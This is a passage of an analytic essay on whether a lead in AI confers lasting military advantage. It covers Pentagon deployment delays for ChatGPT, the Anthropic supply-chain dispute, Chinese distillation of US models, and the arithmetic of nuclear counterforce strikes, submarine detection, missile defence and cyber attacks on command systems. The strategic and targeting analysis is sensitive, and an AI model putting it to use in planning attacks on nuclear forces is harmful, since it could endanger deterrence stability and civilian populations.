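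The portal reached people quickly, but at least one of its models took longer than 30 days to arrive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for the portal on February 9. It went live 203 days later, on August 31, after what Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes as months of security testing. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the time horizon of the best public models would grow about 1.2-fold in 30 days and 3.6-fold in 203 days. The 203-day figure overstates the effect of the delay if OpenAI installed a newer model than it had in February, and later updates should be faster than the first approval. But a force that took 203 days to deploy every model would be almost seven months behind the frontier, close to the upper end of China's reported lag of three to seven months.

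Access is also only part of what makes a model useful. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official attributed the difference to missing connections, saying that GenAI.mil could not work inside their inbox and that they couldn't use it to build agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own. Another official had said in April that staff had already built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil, so access or expectations evidently varied. One person's estimate is weak evidence of the size of the effect, but it suggests that an older model with good connections could do more for a headquarters than a newer one without them.

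Most of this use is also far from combat. As of September, the portal ran on a network for sensitive but unclassified work, and ChatGPT's tasks there included planning, logistics and travel forms. Officials intended to extend the newest models to secret and top-secret networks. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said the Pentagon lacked computing capacity and needed to choose models of the right size for each task. If the newest model needs the most computing power, a force short of it has to ration that model, and many users will keep working with older ones.

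### Replacing Claude

A dispute with Anthropic tested how easily the Pentagon could swap one model for another. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. When talks failed early in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered personnel to remove the company's products from national security systems (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

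On September 10, more than six months later, Under Secretary Emil Michael said about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers. The Maven Smart System and other Palantir work had moved months earlier. This is reasonable evidence that a force can replace the model inside a working military platform within months, though removing a model from every classified system took longer. Michael admitted that relying on a single supplier had been a mistake, since any company can fall behind.

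It is less clear how well the replacements work. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Anthropic's model and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. But he was defending his side of the dispute, and the users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an older Claude. If so, their preference could reflect a difference between model generations rather than companies.

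The courts have only partly reversed the order. A federal judge in California struck down the blacklist on August 27 (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). In October, 17 former U.S. officials asked the appeals court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*).

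A country can therefore lead in AI while its armed forces go without one of its leading models. A state avoids this risk if it builds its own models or installs ones that anyone can download. The supplier of a downloaded model can't withdraw the copy already in use or change its terms.

### Who gains from a new technology

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that how much an armed force benefits from an innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the organization has to change to use it. He calls this adoption-capacity theory. An expensive innovation that fits existing routines favors rich states that are already strong. A cheap one that requires a different kind of organization can favor newcomers, because established forces have more habits and careers to protect.

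Aircraft carriers required both a lot of money and major organizational change. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy saw carriers largely as support for battleships, and the American and Japanese navies overtook it. Suicide bombing needs little money, yet some long-established militant groups never adopted it. Horowitz argues that this was partly because they found it hard to change methods and structures they had built up over decades.

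Under this theory, how quickly rivals can copy a military use of AI depends on the use. A chat assistant on an office computer is fairly cheap and barely changes who does what, so both sides can adopt it quickly and neither gains much over the other. Terminal guidance modules for drones are cheap and easy to learn to use, so they should spread quickly too. Allowing software to assign targets across an army, navy and air force is much harder, because each service would have to share its data and give up some control over its own weapons. A large gap between rivals is most likely in this last use, and it would favor the force that reorganized first, even if its model was a few months older.

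Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more skeptical that rivals can catch up by copying. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they compare Germany's response to HMS Dreadnought with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany had its own dreadnought in service within three years, because much of the knowledge its shipyards needed was already available in industry. A modern fighter has a vast number of interacting parts, and much of the knowledge needed to make them work exists only in the experience of teams that built earlier fighters. China therefore needed many years to develop a comparable aircraft, and struggled with the engines in particular, despite extensive cyber espionage.

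Their argument fits an AI model poorly, because what a model learns in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers in a file that can be copied. A spy who steals a jet engine's blueprints still has to learn to build the engine, but one who steals the weights can run an exact copy of the model on suitable chips. The argument applies much better to a whole military system. An AI-run air defense also needs radars, communications, interceptors and crews who know when the software is wrong, and stealing the weights provides none of these.

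Military data might be similarly hard to copy. Hegseth claims that no other military can replicate the data American forces have recorded in two decades of operations. But that data would help most in similar wars, and the United States fought largely against insurgents in those years. Training a model on records of insurgents in Afghanistan may do little to help it find Chinese warships.

### Whether constraint helps an army adapt

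In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article for the US Army War College, Branko Ruzic (2026) disputes that a richer force with better models has the advantage. The article compares three ways of acquiring military AI. Western forces put legal compliance and testing first, and typically take five to ten years to move from concept to deployment. Russia fields imperfect weapons and corrects them in combat. China, on this account, combines commercial technology, state direction and rapid experiments. Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system that depends on donations, volunteer engineers and a public willing to take risks, and doubts that a country at peace could reproduce it.

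Ruzic's main example is Russia's Lancet drone, which costs $30,000 to $35,000. Sanctions limited Russia's access to advanced parts, so its engineers chose a simple design that they could build in quantity and improve within weeks of a complaint from the front. Ruzic argues that these constraints made Russia better at adapting than Western forces with larger budgets.

The evidence for fast adaptation is stronger than the evidence that constraint caused it. Russia was at war and Western forces were not, so combat alone could explain the difference. Ukraine adapted at least as quickly with extensive Western help. The Lancet also relied on smuggled Western components, including computer modules from the American company Nvidia, so Russia partly evaded the constraint. Ruzic describes China as having abundant resources and still adapting quickly, but infers this from outward signs because Chinese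 military institutions are opaque.

Ruzic's comparison of speeds is also uneven. It sets Western programs of five to ten years against enemy adaptation cycles of six to 18 months. The Western figure covers developing a new weapon from scratch, while the Russian examples are changes to an existing weapon. Western firms can make such changes quickly too. Ruzic notes that German contractors now send software updates directly to Ukraine based on combat results.

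Ruzic's recommendation to measure cost per effect is more convincing, though the example needs adjusting. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 munition that destroys one costs a tenth as much. The example assumes that every cheap munition succeeds. At the 77.7% hit rate that Russia claims for the Lancet, the cost rises to about $39,000 per hit. The munition loses its cost advantage only if the hit rate falls to 10%. But a Reaper also conducts surveillance for hours, and a Lancet often needs a separate reconnaissance drone to find its target, so the two prices don't cover quite the same job.

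If war speeds up adoption, the gap between two forces on the first day is a poor guide to the gap a year later. A force that enters the war with better AI can lose its advantage to an opponent that learns faster. Combat can also make delays intolerable, so a force that starts with outdated software can catch up. Fighting also lets each side capture and study the other's weapons. Russian specialists have examined captured Bumblebees, AI-guided attack drones that Ukraine began using by early 2025, and praised the quality of their components.

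### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and records its answers. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. Answers that include the teacher's reasoning are especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result.

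Distillation is cheap, but the best-known figures understate its cost. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600, compared with $82,000 to train Llama, the Meta model it used. The Stanford researchers started with an already trained Llama model, so the $600 covered only teaching it to follow instructions. A rival still needs a capable model of its own before it can learn much from a better one.

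On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese firms. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy organization SCSP, reports these counts and notes that nobody has independently verified them.

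The Chinese government rejects the accusations. It calls the American position "hegemonism" and argues that US firms do similar things, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation. Moonshot denies that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Distillation is a standard method that developers also use on their own models, so the dispute is mainly about permission. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

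Reuters also found distillation in Chinese military research. It reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, including over 60 that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, had analyzed. In one paper, researchers from a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize military software code. They used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. Cheung concludes that Chinese military scientists are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions.

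The papers prove interest and access, but they don't show that the Chinese military gets frontier abilities within months. The code paper appeared in 2025, and OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 in 2022. Another group, at a university close to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, to help build a system for monitoring social media. Published research may lag well behind secret work.

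Two of the other examples concern a different use of distillation, which is fitting a large model onto small hardware. Researchers at China's National University of Defence Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could run it and keep navigating after losing communications. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with target recognition in simulated operations at sea. American forces could use the same method to put their own best models on drones, so distillation can speed up a leader's adoption as well as a follower's copying.

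### How much copying explains the narrow gap

Elbaum calls distillation a major reason the American lead is narrowing. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). None of them offers a way to separate the effect of copying from that of China's own progress.

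Even the size of the gap depends on the measure. Elbaum points to Arena, a ranking based on which of two answers users prefer, where the American lead fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, so their zero point is arbitrary and a percentage lead means little. At a rating of about 1,500, a 2.7% lead is roughly 40 points, so users prefer the American model about 56% of the time. They might prefer it for its style, which has little military value.

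SCSP measures the American lead with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines more than 50 tests. On this index, the lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and then widened to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by five points.

The largest known campaign probably explains little of this because it came too late. Anthropic attributes 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, all between April and June 2026, more than a year after the gap was at its narrowest. It attributes only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the company that had nearly closed the gap. DeepSeek could have copied other American models, or used Claude without Anthropic noticing, so copying could still have had a large effect. But the figures are consistent with the view, which SCSP also accepts, that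 Chinese engineers achieved a good deal themselves.

The amount of data supports the same conclusion. If exchanges averaged 2,000 words, 44.8 million exchanges would contain about 90 billion words. Elbaum writes that training a frontier model from scratch takes trillions of pieces of data. The copied answers are probably far more useful per word than ordinary text, so they could add a lot in the last stages of training, but they could not have replaced the earlier stages.

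A clean test would be to cut off access and see whether the gap grows. Until someone does that, we can say only that distillation probably shortens China's delay by some unknown amount. It is unlikely to eliminate the delay, because developers can't train on a new model's answers until they have access to that model. They can start quickly once they do, though. SCSP cites a report that MiniMax, another Chinese company, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release.

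Elbaum proposes that developers give the Pentagon exclusive access to breakthrough models before releasing them to the public. If a new model took as long to reach GenAI.mil as ChatGPT did, three months of exclusive access would end before most personnel could use it. The plan could work if security testing began well before release, which is one reason Elbaum also wants Pentagon liaison staff inside the companies.

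### How much of the lead reaches the field

Adoption and copying both affect the lead that counts in combat:

lead in the field = lead in models + follower's adoption time − leader's adoption time

Copying shortens the leader's lead in models, but the military lead also depends on how long each side takes to field them. Suppose the leader is five months ahead in models and needs seven months to field one. A rival that needs two months catches up completely, while one that needs a year falls ten months behind. Differences in adoption time can easily exceed today's lead in models, so a modest lead is more likely to shrink, grow or reverse by the time both sides have fielded their models than to stay the same.

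For routine staff work, the military gap will usually shrink, because both sides can get adequate models and a better one adds little to a travel form or a supply report. The side with the better model keeps more of its lead in hacking, because hacking needs no new weapons, so even a few months of exclusive access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview can be valuable. Better drone software can reach the front within weeks, but the other side then sees the result, recovers the wreckage and begins to respond.

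A gap is most likely to widen where using a better model requires new weapons and a new way of fighting. If only one side has the sensors, data links and trained crews to use the model, its rival gains almost nothing by copying the model alone. Most of that advantage would come from years of earlier investment, and it might survive even if the rival had the better model.

Applying the formula to the United States and China requires knowing how long each takes to field a model. American officials publish some of their delays, but there is no comparable public record for Chinese units. Faster Chinese adoption could cancel the American lead in models without any change in published test scores.

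## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear deterrent

Even if an AI lead lasts long enough for a military to adopt the technology before rivals copy it, the lead may be of limited use against a country with second-strike capability. To remove the threat of retaliation, an attacker would need a successful counterforce strike, which destroys the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Aschenbrenner expected a lead in superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. Specialists on submarines and nuclear strategy disagree about whether any technology could defeat a nuclear deterrent.

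### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

In most battles, destroying 95% of the enemy's force is a crushing victory. In a counterforce strike it could be a catastrophe for the attacker, because a single surviving warhead can destroy the center of a city. Suppose the defender has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

average number of survivors = 300 × (1 − p)

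chance that none survives = p^300

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15 | About 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising p from 50% to 95% would be an extraordinary achievement, but the attacker would still have almost no chance of escaping retaliation. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% increases the chance of complete success from 5% to 74%, and a 90% chance would require a p of 99.965%. The threshold is far higher than in any conventional battle, and it is very sharp because nearly all of the benefit comes from the last percentage point.

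A larger arsenal is even harder to eliminate completely. With a 99.9% chance of eliminating each warhead, the chance of eliminating them all falls to 55% for 600 warheads and 37% for 1,000. Pimpale cites Pentagon estimates that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and about 600 in 2025.

Warheads don't face independent risks, though, because many share a hiding place. Suppose three submarines at sea carry 40 warheads each, and each warhead has a 95% chance of being destroyed. An average of six warheads survive in every row below, but the chance that the attacker destroys all 120 varies enormously.

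| How the attacker destroys the warheads | Chance that none survives | Survivors if the strike is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.2% | Usually about 6 |
| One submarine at a time | 86% | Usually 40 |
| All three submarines or none | 95% | 120 |

The last row describes a detection method that works against the whole fleet or not at all. Discovering such a method could take an attacker past the threshold much more suddenly than steady improvements in missiles would. But if the attacker's software misjudged how the submarines move or sound, it could miss every submarine, and all 120 warheads would survive. The 5% risk of this is only the attacker's estimate.

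### Six requirements and their cost

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large AI lead could make such a strike a realistic possibility by the mid-2030s. The attacker would have to meet six requirements at once:

1. Prevent the defender from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles before the attacking ones land.
2. Find and destroy the defender's nuclear-armed submarines.
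3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers, the trucks that carry some Russian and Chinese missiles.
4. Destroy the missiles in its silos, which are hardened underground shafts.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive and are launched in retaliation.
6. Overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks none of these is physically impossible to meet, but they have protected deterrence because meeting them on the necessary scale costs too much. Pimpale measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends to cancel a weapon divided by what the weapon costs the other side. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the ratio is 10 and the defender of a city loses the competition. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1.

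That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten, which would only make an interceptor cost the same as the missile. Even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. In the accounts Pimpale cites from two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development makes up 28–48% of spending, administration and sales 21–22%, and producing and launching the rockets 31–51%. If AI made research, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. To reach a factor of ten, production and launch costs would also have to fall by about 70–80%.

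Pimpale argues that design work also accounts for much of the production cost. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers development and testing, spread over a small number of units. This is a good reason to expect large savings on specialized parts, but a weaker reason to expect them on fuel, metal structures and launches.

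The ratio also depends on how many interceptors each missile requires:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptor cost × interceptors per warhead × warheads per missile) ÷ missile cost

The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its whole territory against long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts the chance that each one hits at 55%. At that rate, a defender needs six interceptors per warhead for a 99% chance of stopping it, if the interceptors fail independently. A submarine's missile can carry up to eight warheads. Having that chance against each of the eight would take 48 interceptors, which would cost $4.8 million even at $100,000 each, nearly five times the price of the missile.

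Pimpale proposes attacking missiles from orbit just after launch, because a missile is a single target until it releases its warheads. The plan would put about 100,000 interceptors in space for roughly $20 billion, or $200,000 each. But interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth, so most are far from any given launch. If one in a thousand were within reach, only 100 would be usable, at an effective cost of $200 million each. Pimpale acknowledges that a submarine firing ten or more missiles in quick succession could exhaust the nearby interceptors.

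Missile defense matters so much to this plan because it can stop warheads that survive the strike. If a strike destroys 99% of warheads and a defense stops 90% of the rest, together they stop 99.9%. In the example with 300 warheads, that gives the attacker a 74% chance of escaping unharmed. If the strike destroys only 95% and the defense is the same, the chance is 22%. These figures assume that the surviving missiles arrive separately, but a submarine's missiles would arrive together.

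### Silos and mobile launchers

Some of the requirements became easier to meet before modern AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Lieber and Press argued that better accuracy was making hardened silos vulnerable and that better sensors were making mobile weapons harder to hide. They concluded that nuclear deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons.

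The effect of accuracy is a clear case of gradual progress crossing a threshold. Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the target within which half of the warheads land. If errors scatter evenly around the target, then:

chance of destroying a silo = 1 − 0.5^((radius of destruction ÷ CEP)²)

The radius of destruction is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. When it equals the CEP, an attack on 200 silos with one warhead per silo leaves 100 intact. Halving the CEP leaves about 12, and cutting it to a third leaves fewer than one. But if one in ten missiles fails to work, 20 silos survive even if every working missile hits its target, and sending two missiles at each silo still leaves about two.

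Greater accuracy also allows smaller warheads. Pimpale, citing Lieber and Press, writes that a missile with a CEP of 50 meters could destroy a silo with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one with a CEP of 10 to 15 meters would need only 0.3 kilotons. A 1986 study estimated that half-megaton explosions on American silos would kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people through fallout. Pimpale thinks a strike with very small warheads might kill tens of thousands, which leaders might find easier to contemplate. But as of 2017 no country had deployed an intercontinental missile with a CEP of 50 meters, and bomber bases, which the attacker would also have to destroy, tend to be closer to cities.

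Even an accurate strike on missile silos fails if the defender has already launched the missiles. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, which gives the defender some time to launch first. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in about ten minutes. Lieber and Press estimated in an earlier article that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to decide whether to launch. Pimpale considers striking before the defender can launch the requirement that depends least on AI, because the submarines and missiles already exist.

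Mobile launchers are easier to find than submarines because they are large trucks that travel on roads and, in peacetime, mostly sit in known garrisons. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along a satellite's path into a detailed image, and it works at night and through clouds. The United States plans a satellite network for tracking moving vehicles, with the first launches in 2028. But defenders can cheaply cover roads with metal mesh that blocks radar, hide launchers in tunnels and build decoys. Pimpale estimates that this would take a few months. If each launcher had nine convincing decoys, an attacker would have to destroy all ten vehicles to be sure of eliminating one missile.

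### Finding submarines

Submarines are usually the strongest obstacle to a disarming strike. Seawater absorbs radar waves, and modern submarines are so quiet that two carrying nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. Each submarine can carry dozens of warheads, and some can carry as many as 200, so an attack that destroyed every other weapon could still fail if it missed one submarine.

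Submarines were once easier to find. In the 1980s the Soviet fleet lagged in quieting its submarines, so the US Navy could detect them with networks of underwater microphones and follow them with its own submarines. This left the Soviet deterrent at sea vulnerable. A former commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Russian and Chinese submarines have since become quieter, and a retired American intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding even the Chinese ones in a crisis.

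Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, examines whether new sensors could reverse this. An attacker needs a fresh position for every submarine at the moment of the strike, because submarines keep moving. If a submarine travels at 9 kilometers per hour in an unknown direction, the area that might contain it grows with the square of the time since the last sighting, to about 7 square kilometers after ten minutes, 250 after an hour and 9,000 after six hours.

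False alarms make missile submarines harder to find. American submarines can patrol tens of millions of square kilometers. Suppose a search covers 30 million square kilometers and produces one false alarm per 100,000. Each sweep would produce 300 false contacts, compared with the eight or nine American missile submarines normally at sea. Better software that cut the error rate tenfold would leave 30, few enough that an attacker might consider striking every contact. A modest AI improvement could also have an abrupt effect in this way, but only if the sensors detect the real submarines.

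Satellite radar could detect a deep submarine only indirectly, through the faint disturbances its wake creates on the surface. Stefanick cites Chinese simulations in which the chance of detection dropped sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, or when the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are usually both slow and deep. Stefanick finds no evidence that such radar can detect them reliably with few false alarms, and thinks it may be more useful for finding attack submarines that enter a defender's shallow home waters.

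Lidar, which measures reflected laser light, can detect even a submarine that is barely moving. Pimpale writes that it can reach submarines within 200 meters of the surface. CSIS's *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* traces that figure to ALMDS, a US Navy system that searches for mines from a helicopter. Another figure in circulation, 500 meters, comes from projections for Guanlan, a Chinese ocean research project. Neither figure shows that a satellite hundreds of kilometers up can detect submarines at those depths.

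Searching for submarines with satellite lasers would be demanding, according to Stefanick's estimate of the power required. In one published model, a satellite needs about one joule per laser pulse to get a usable return from the ocean. A satellite moving at 7 kilometers per second would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine ten meters wide three times as it passed. That requires a 2-kilowatt laser, a fifth of the minimum power for a laser weapon. If its beam covered a strip ten meters wide, the satellite would scan about 6,000 square kilometers a day. Covering 30 million square kilometers once a day would take about 5,000 satellites, even if they were always over the search area. Adding beams would speed up the search but multiply the power required.

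Clouds also block lidar, and cloud cover over the Taiwan Strait ranges from 50% to nearly 80%. Pimpale replies that an attacker planning a surprise can wait for good weather. If each of three submarines has a 35% chance of being under clear sky, all three will be under clear sky at once on about one day in 23. An attacker could wait for such a day in peacetime, but waiting is much less useful in a crisis. A submarine below the laser's reach would remain hidden even in clear weather, and a fairly weak light source on the surface could imitate or mask the returning signal.

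Other sensors work only at short range. A submarine's steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor a thousand times more sensitive reaches only ten times as far. Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Pimpale mentions a Chinese detector from 2017 with a possible range of 6 kilometers. At that range, covering 30 million square kilometers would take at least 265,000 detectors. Covering one million square kilometers would take about 9,000. That area is closer to the size of the protected home waters that Russian and Chinese submarines use, but the defender's ships and aircraft could remove the detectors there.

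Underwater drones could instead follow a submarine from port. Stefanick describes a Chinese study of a large drone whose improved power source would let it travel 2,780 kilometers at 9.3 kilometers per hour. At that speed, the drone would run out of energy in about 12 days, while a submarine can stay submerged for months. At 19 kilometers per hour, the drone would last about 30 hours. Small nuclear reactors could eventually solve the energy problem, and better AI would help the drone navigate and keep track of its target. But the submarine could lead the drone past sensors or warships from the submarine's own side.

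Researchers still disagree about whether missile submarines will be able to stay hidden. In *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, Sanchez (2026) finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. Sanchez calls the gains "evolutionary rather than revolutionary" and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. According to the subtitle of ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?*, the task of staying hidden "may be insuperable". Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is building a network of sensors from the seabed to space.

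Stefanick expects new technology to protect submarines more than it threatens them, partly because the technology is easier to use near home. That reason assumes that the United States, China and Russia improve their sensors at about the same pace, but in Pimpale's scenario only one side has the best AI. Clouds, depth and distance would limit sensors even if progress were unequal, so they are the better reason to doubt that a lead in AI would soon expose submarines in the open ocean. A country with a few noisy submarines in a small area would be more vulnerable.

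### A strike nobody can rehearse

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs, think it would be as hard for a country to be confident that a disarming strike would work as to develop the ability to carry one out. They told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a country cannot test such a strike on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, and whether that belief would be enough for the president to order an attack.

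To be 95% confident that a method fails less than once in a thousand times, an engineer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. An attacker without real tests could run that many simulations, but they would all share the same assumptions about the enemy's submarines, decoys and orders. If one of those assumptions were wrong, the strike would fail even though every simulation had succeeded. Tracking submarines in peacetime would provide some real evidence, but it wouldn't show how they would behave once a war began.

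According to Rodriguez's summary of the interview, even a 95% effective strike would also leave the basic situation unchanged. This argument is most convincing for an unprovoked attack, where the alternative is peace. A leader who believed the enemy was about to launch all 300 warheads might strike first in order to face only 15. An imperfect counterforce capability could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even if it were useless for achieving domination.

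Defenders would also respond, and many of their options don't require advanced AI. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention jamming, netting over roads, faster launchers and playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Edward Geist, whose work Perry World House summarizes, argues that AI may help the hiding side more than the searching side because it makes deception more effective. Pimpale answers that the country with better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent the next. That is plausible for jamming, where both sides can change their software quickly, but less so for tunnels, which remain opaque however good the attacker's software is.

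Pimpale also argues that a country able to disarm its rivals would gain enormous leverage without firing a missile. Winter-Levy thinks bargaining between nuclear powers depends less on the balance of forces than on which side is willing to run greater risks. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, yet the United States has limited influence over Russia on matters Russian leaders consider vital. For AI to change this, the weaker side would have to believe its weapons had become useless, and an attacker could find that hard to prove without revealing how to hide those weapons.

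### How long the preparations would take

Most of the physical preparations would take years, even with much better AI. The estimates below are Pimpale's, except for the Columbia-class schedule, which comes from *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

| Project | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Covers and decoys for mobile launchers | A few months |
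| New reconnaissance satellites | At least one to two years |
| A system for tracking submarines | Two to four years |
| A defense against a weakened retaliation | Three to five years |
| New submarines, with strong help from AI | Five to seven years |
| The first Columbia-class submarine | 11 years (2020–2031) |

Capable AI may arrive sooner than Pimpale assumed. The longer blog post forecast that models would complete tasks lasting several days by the early 2030s, but METR's time horizons had already reached 27 hours by November 2026. Even if AI speeds up design, the interceptors still have to be built and launched. Putting 100,000 into orbit in three to five years means launching an average of 55 to 91 every day. Pimpale expects production lines and launches to determine how quickly the system can be deployed, and sees mass production as the main technical uncertainty because so much of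 it depends on unwritten know-how.

The attacker needs most of these systems at the same time, so it can't strike until the slowest one is ready. The defender would see satellites and interceptors going up and could send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers or build more warheads. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise some of the work, for example by giving communications satellites a hidden radar function, but a large secret program could leak. Pimpale also expects knowledge of the submarines' positions to improve smoothly while the attacker builds its system. The final step could still be abrupt, because finding all the submarines matters so much more than finding most of them.

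Slow construction also hurts the defender. If an attacker built a working surveillance system in three years and the defender needed six to replace its submarines, the old submarines would be exposed for three years. The Los Alamos paper describes this as a loss of "synchronization between two separate clocks", one for the development of weapons and one for the science available to opponents. Its evidence includes AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. At the rate of progress between 1994 and 2016, researchers would not have reached AlphaFold's accuracy until the 2070s.

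Such a leap in undersea sensing would make Sanchez's timeline of "coming decades" unreliable. But AlphaFold learned from a large public collection of known protein structures, and no navy has a comparable collection of data on its rivals' quietest submarines. The Los Alamos researchers recommend preparing several different means of retaliation so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They acknowledge that this could provoke an arms race.

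Software that analyzes existing intelligence would be much faster to introduce. Winter-Levy notes that the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A new model might find mobile launchers in that material without new satellites, and the other side might not notice. This is the most plausible way for the threat to mobile launchers to grow abruptly, though such software would be less effective against submarines, which leave fewer traces in the data.

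### Attacking the command system

A cyber attack might also avoid the long construction period. The attacker would disable the warning systems that detect an attack or the networks that carry the order to fire, rather than destroy the weapons. Rodriguez's summary describes this as perhaps the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, since a bunker 700 meters underground may protect leaders from explosions but not the networks that connect them to their weapons. The earlier tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how suddenly the ability to complete this kind of task can appear in a new model.

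Those tests, however, involved simulated networks without human defenders. Nuclear command systems are often isolated from the internet, and an attacker that probes them risks revealing the flaw it hopes to use. Governments also send launch orders through several channels, such as satellites, buried cables and different kinds of radio. If an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each of five independent channels, it has a 59% chance of blocking all five. Raising the chance per channel to 99% raises the chance of blocking all five to 95%.

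Secret access also tends to disappear. Suppose the attack depends on five software flaws, and the defender has a 5% chance of closing each one in any month, perhaps by accident during an update. The chance that all five are still open is 46% after three months and less than 5% after a year. An attacker with a much better model might find replacements, but it would have to test them without alerting the defender.

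Even a successful cyber attack would leave the warheads intact. It might delay a launch long enough for missiles to destroy the silos and garrisons, but the defender could eventually repair its networks or send orders another way. The attacker would also still face the submarines at sea. Cutting their communications might not prevent a launch, because some crews may have instructions for what to do if they lose contact with their government. British submarines carry such instructions in a sealed letter from the prime minister, and an attacker would have to guess its contents.

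## Arms races when no one knows where the thresholds lie

A lead in AI can cause a war even if it doesn't enable the leader to defeat a rival's army or nuclear deterrent. A government that expects to be much weaker next year may prefer to fight this year. The political scientist Robert Powell modeled two states that bargain while power shifts between them, and showed that this choice depends heavily on how fast the government expects to weaken.

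### Why a sudden shift is more dangerous

Suppose two states divide income worth 1 from a disputed territory every year. The discount factor is 0.9, so income a year from now is worth 0.9 times as much as income today. All present and future income is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total. Either state can start a war at any time. The winner takes all the income from then on, and the war costs each side 1.

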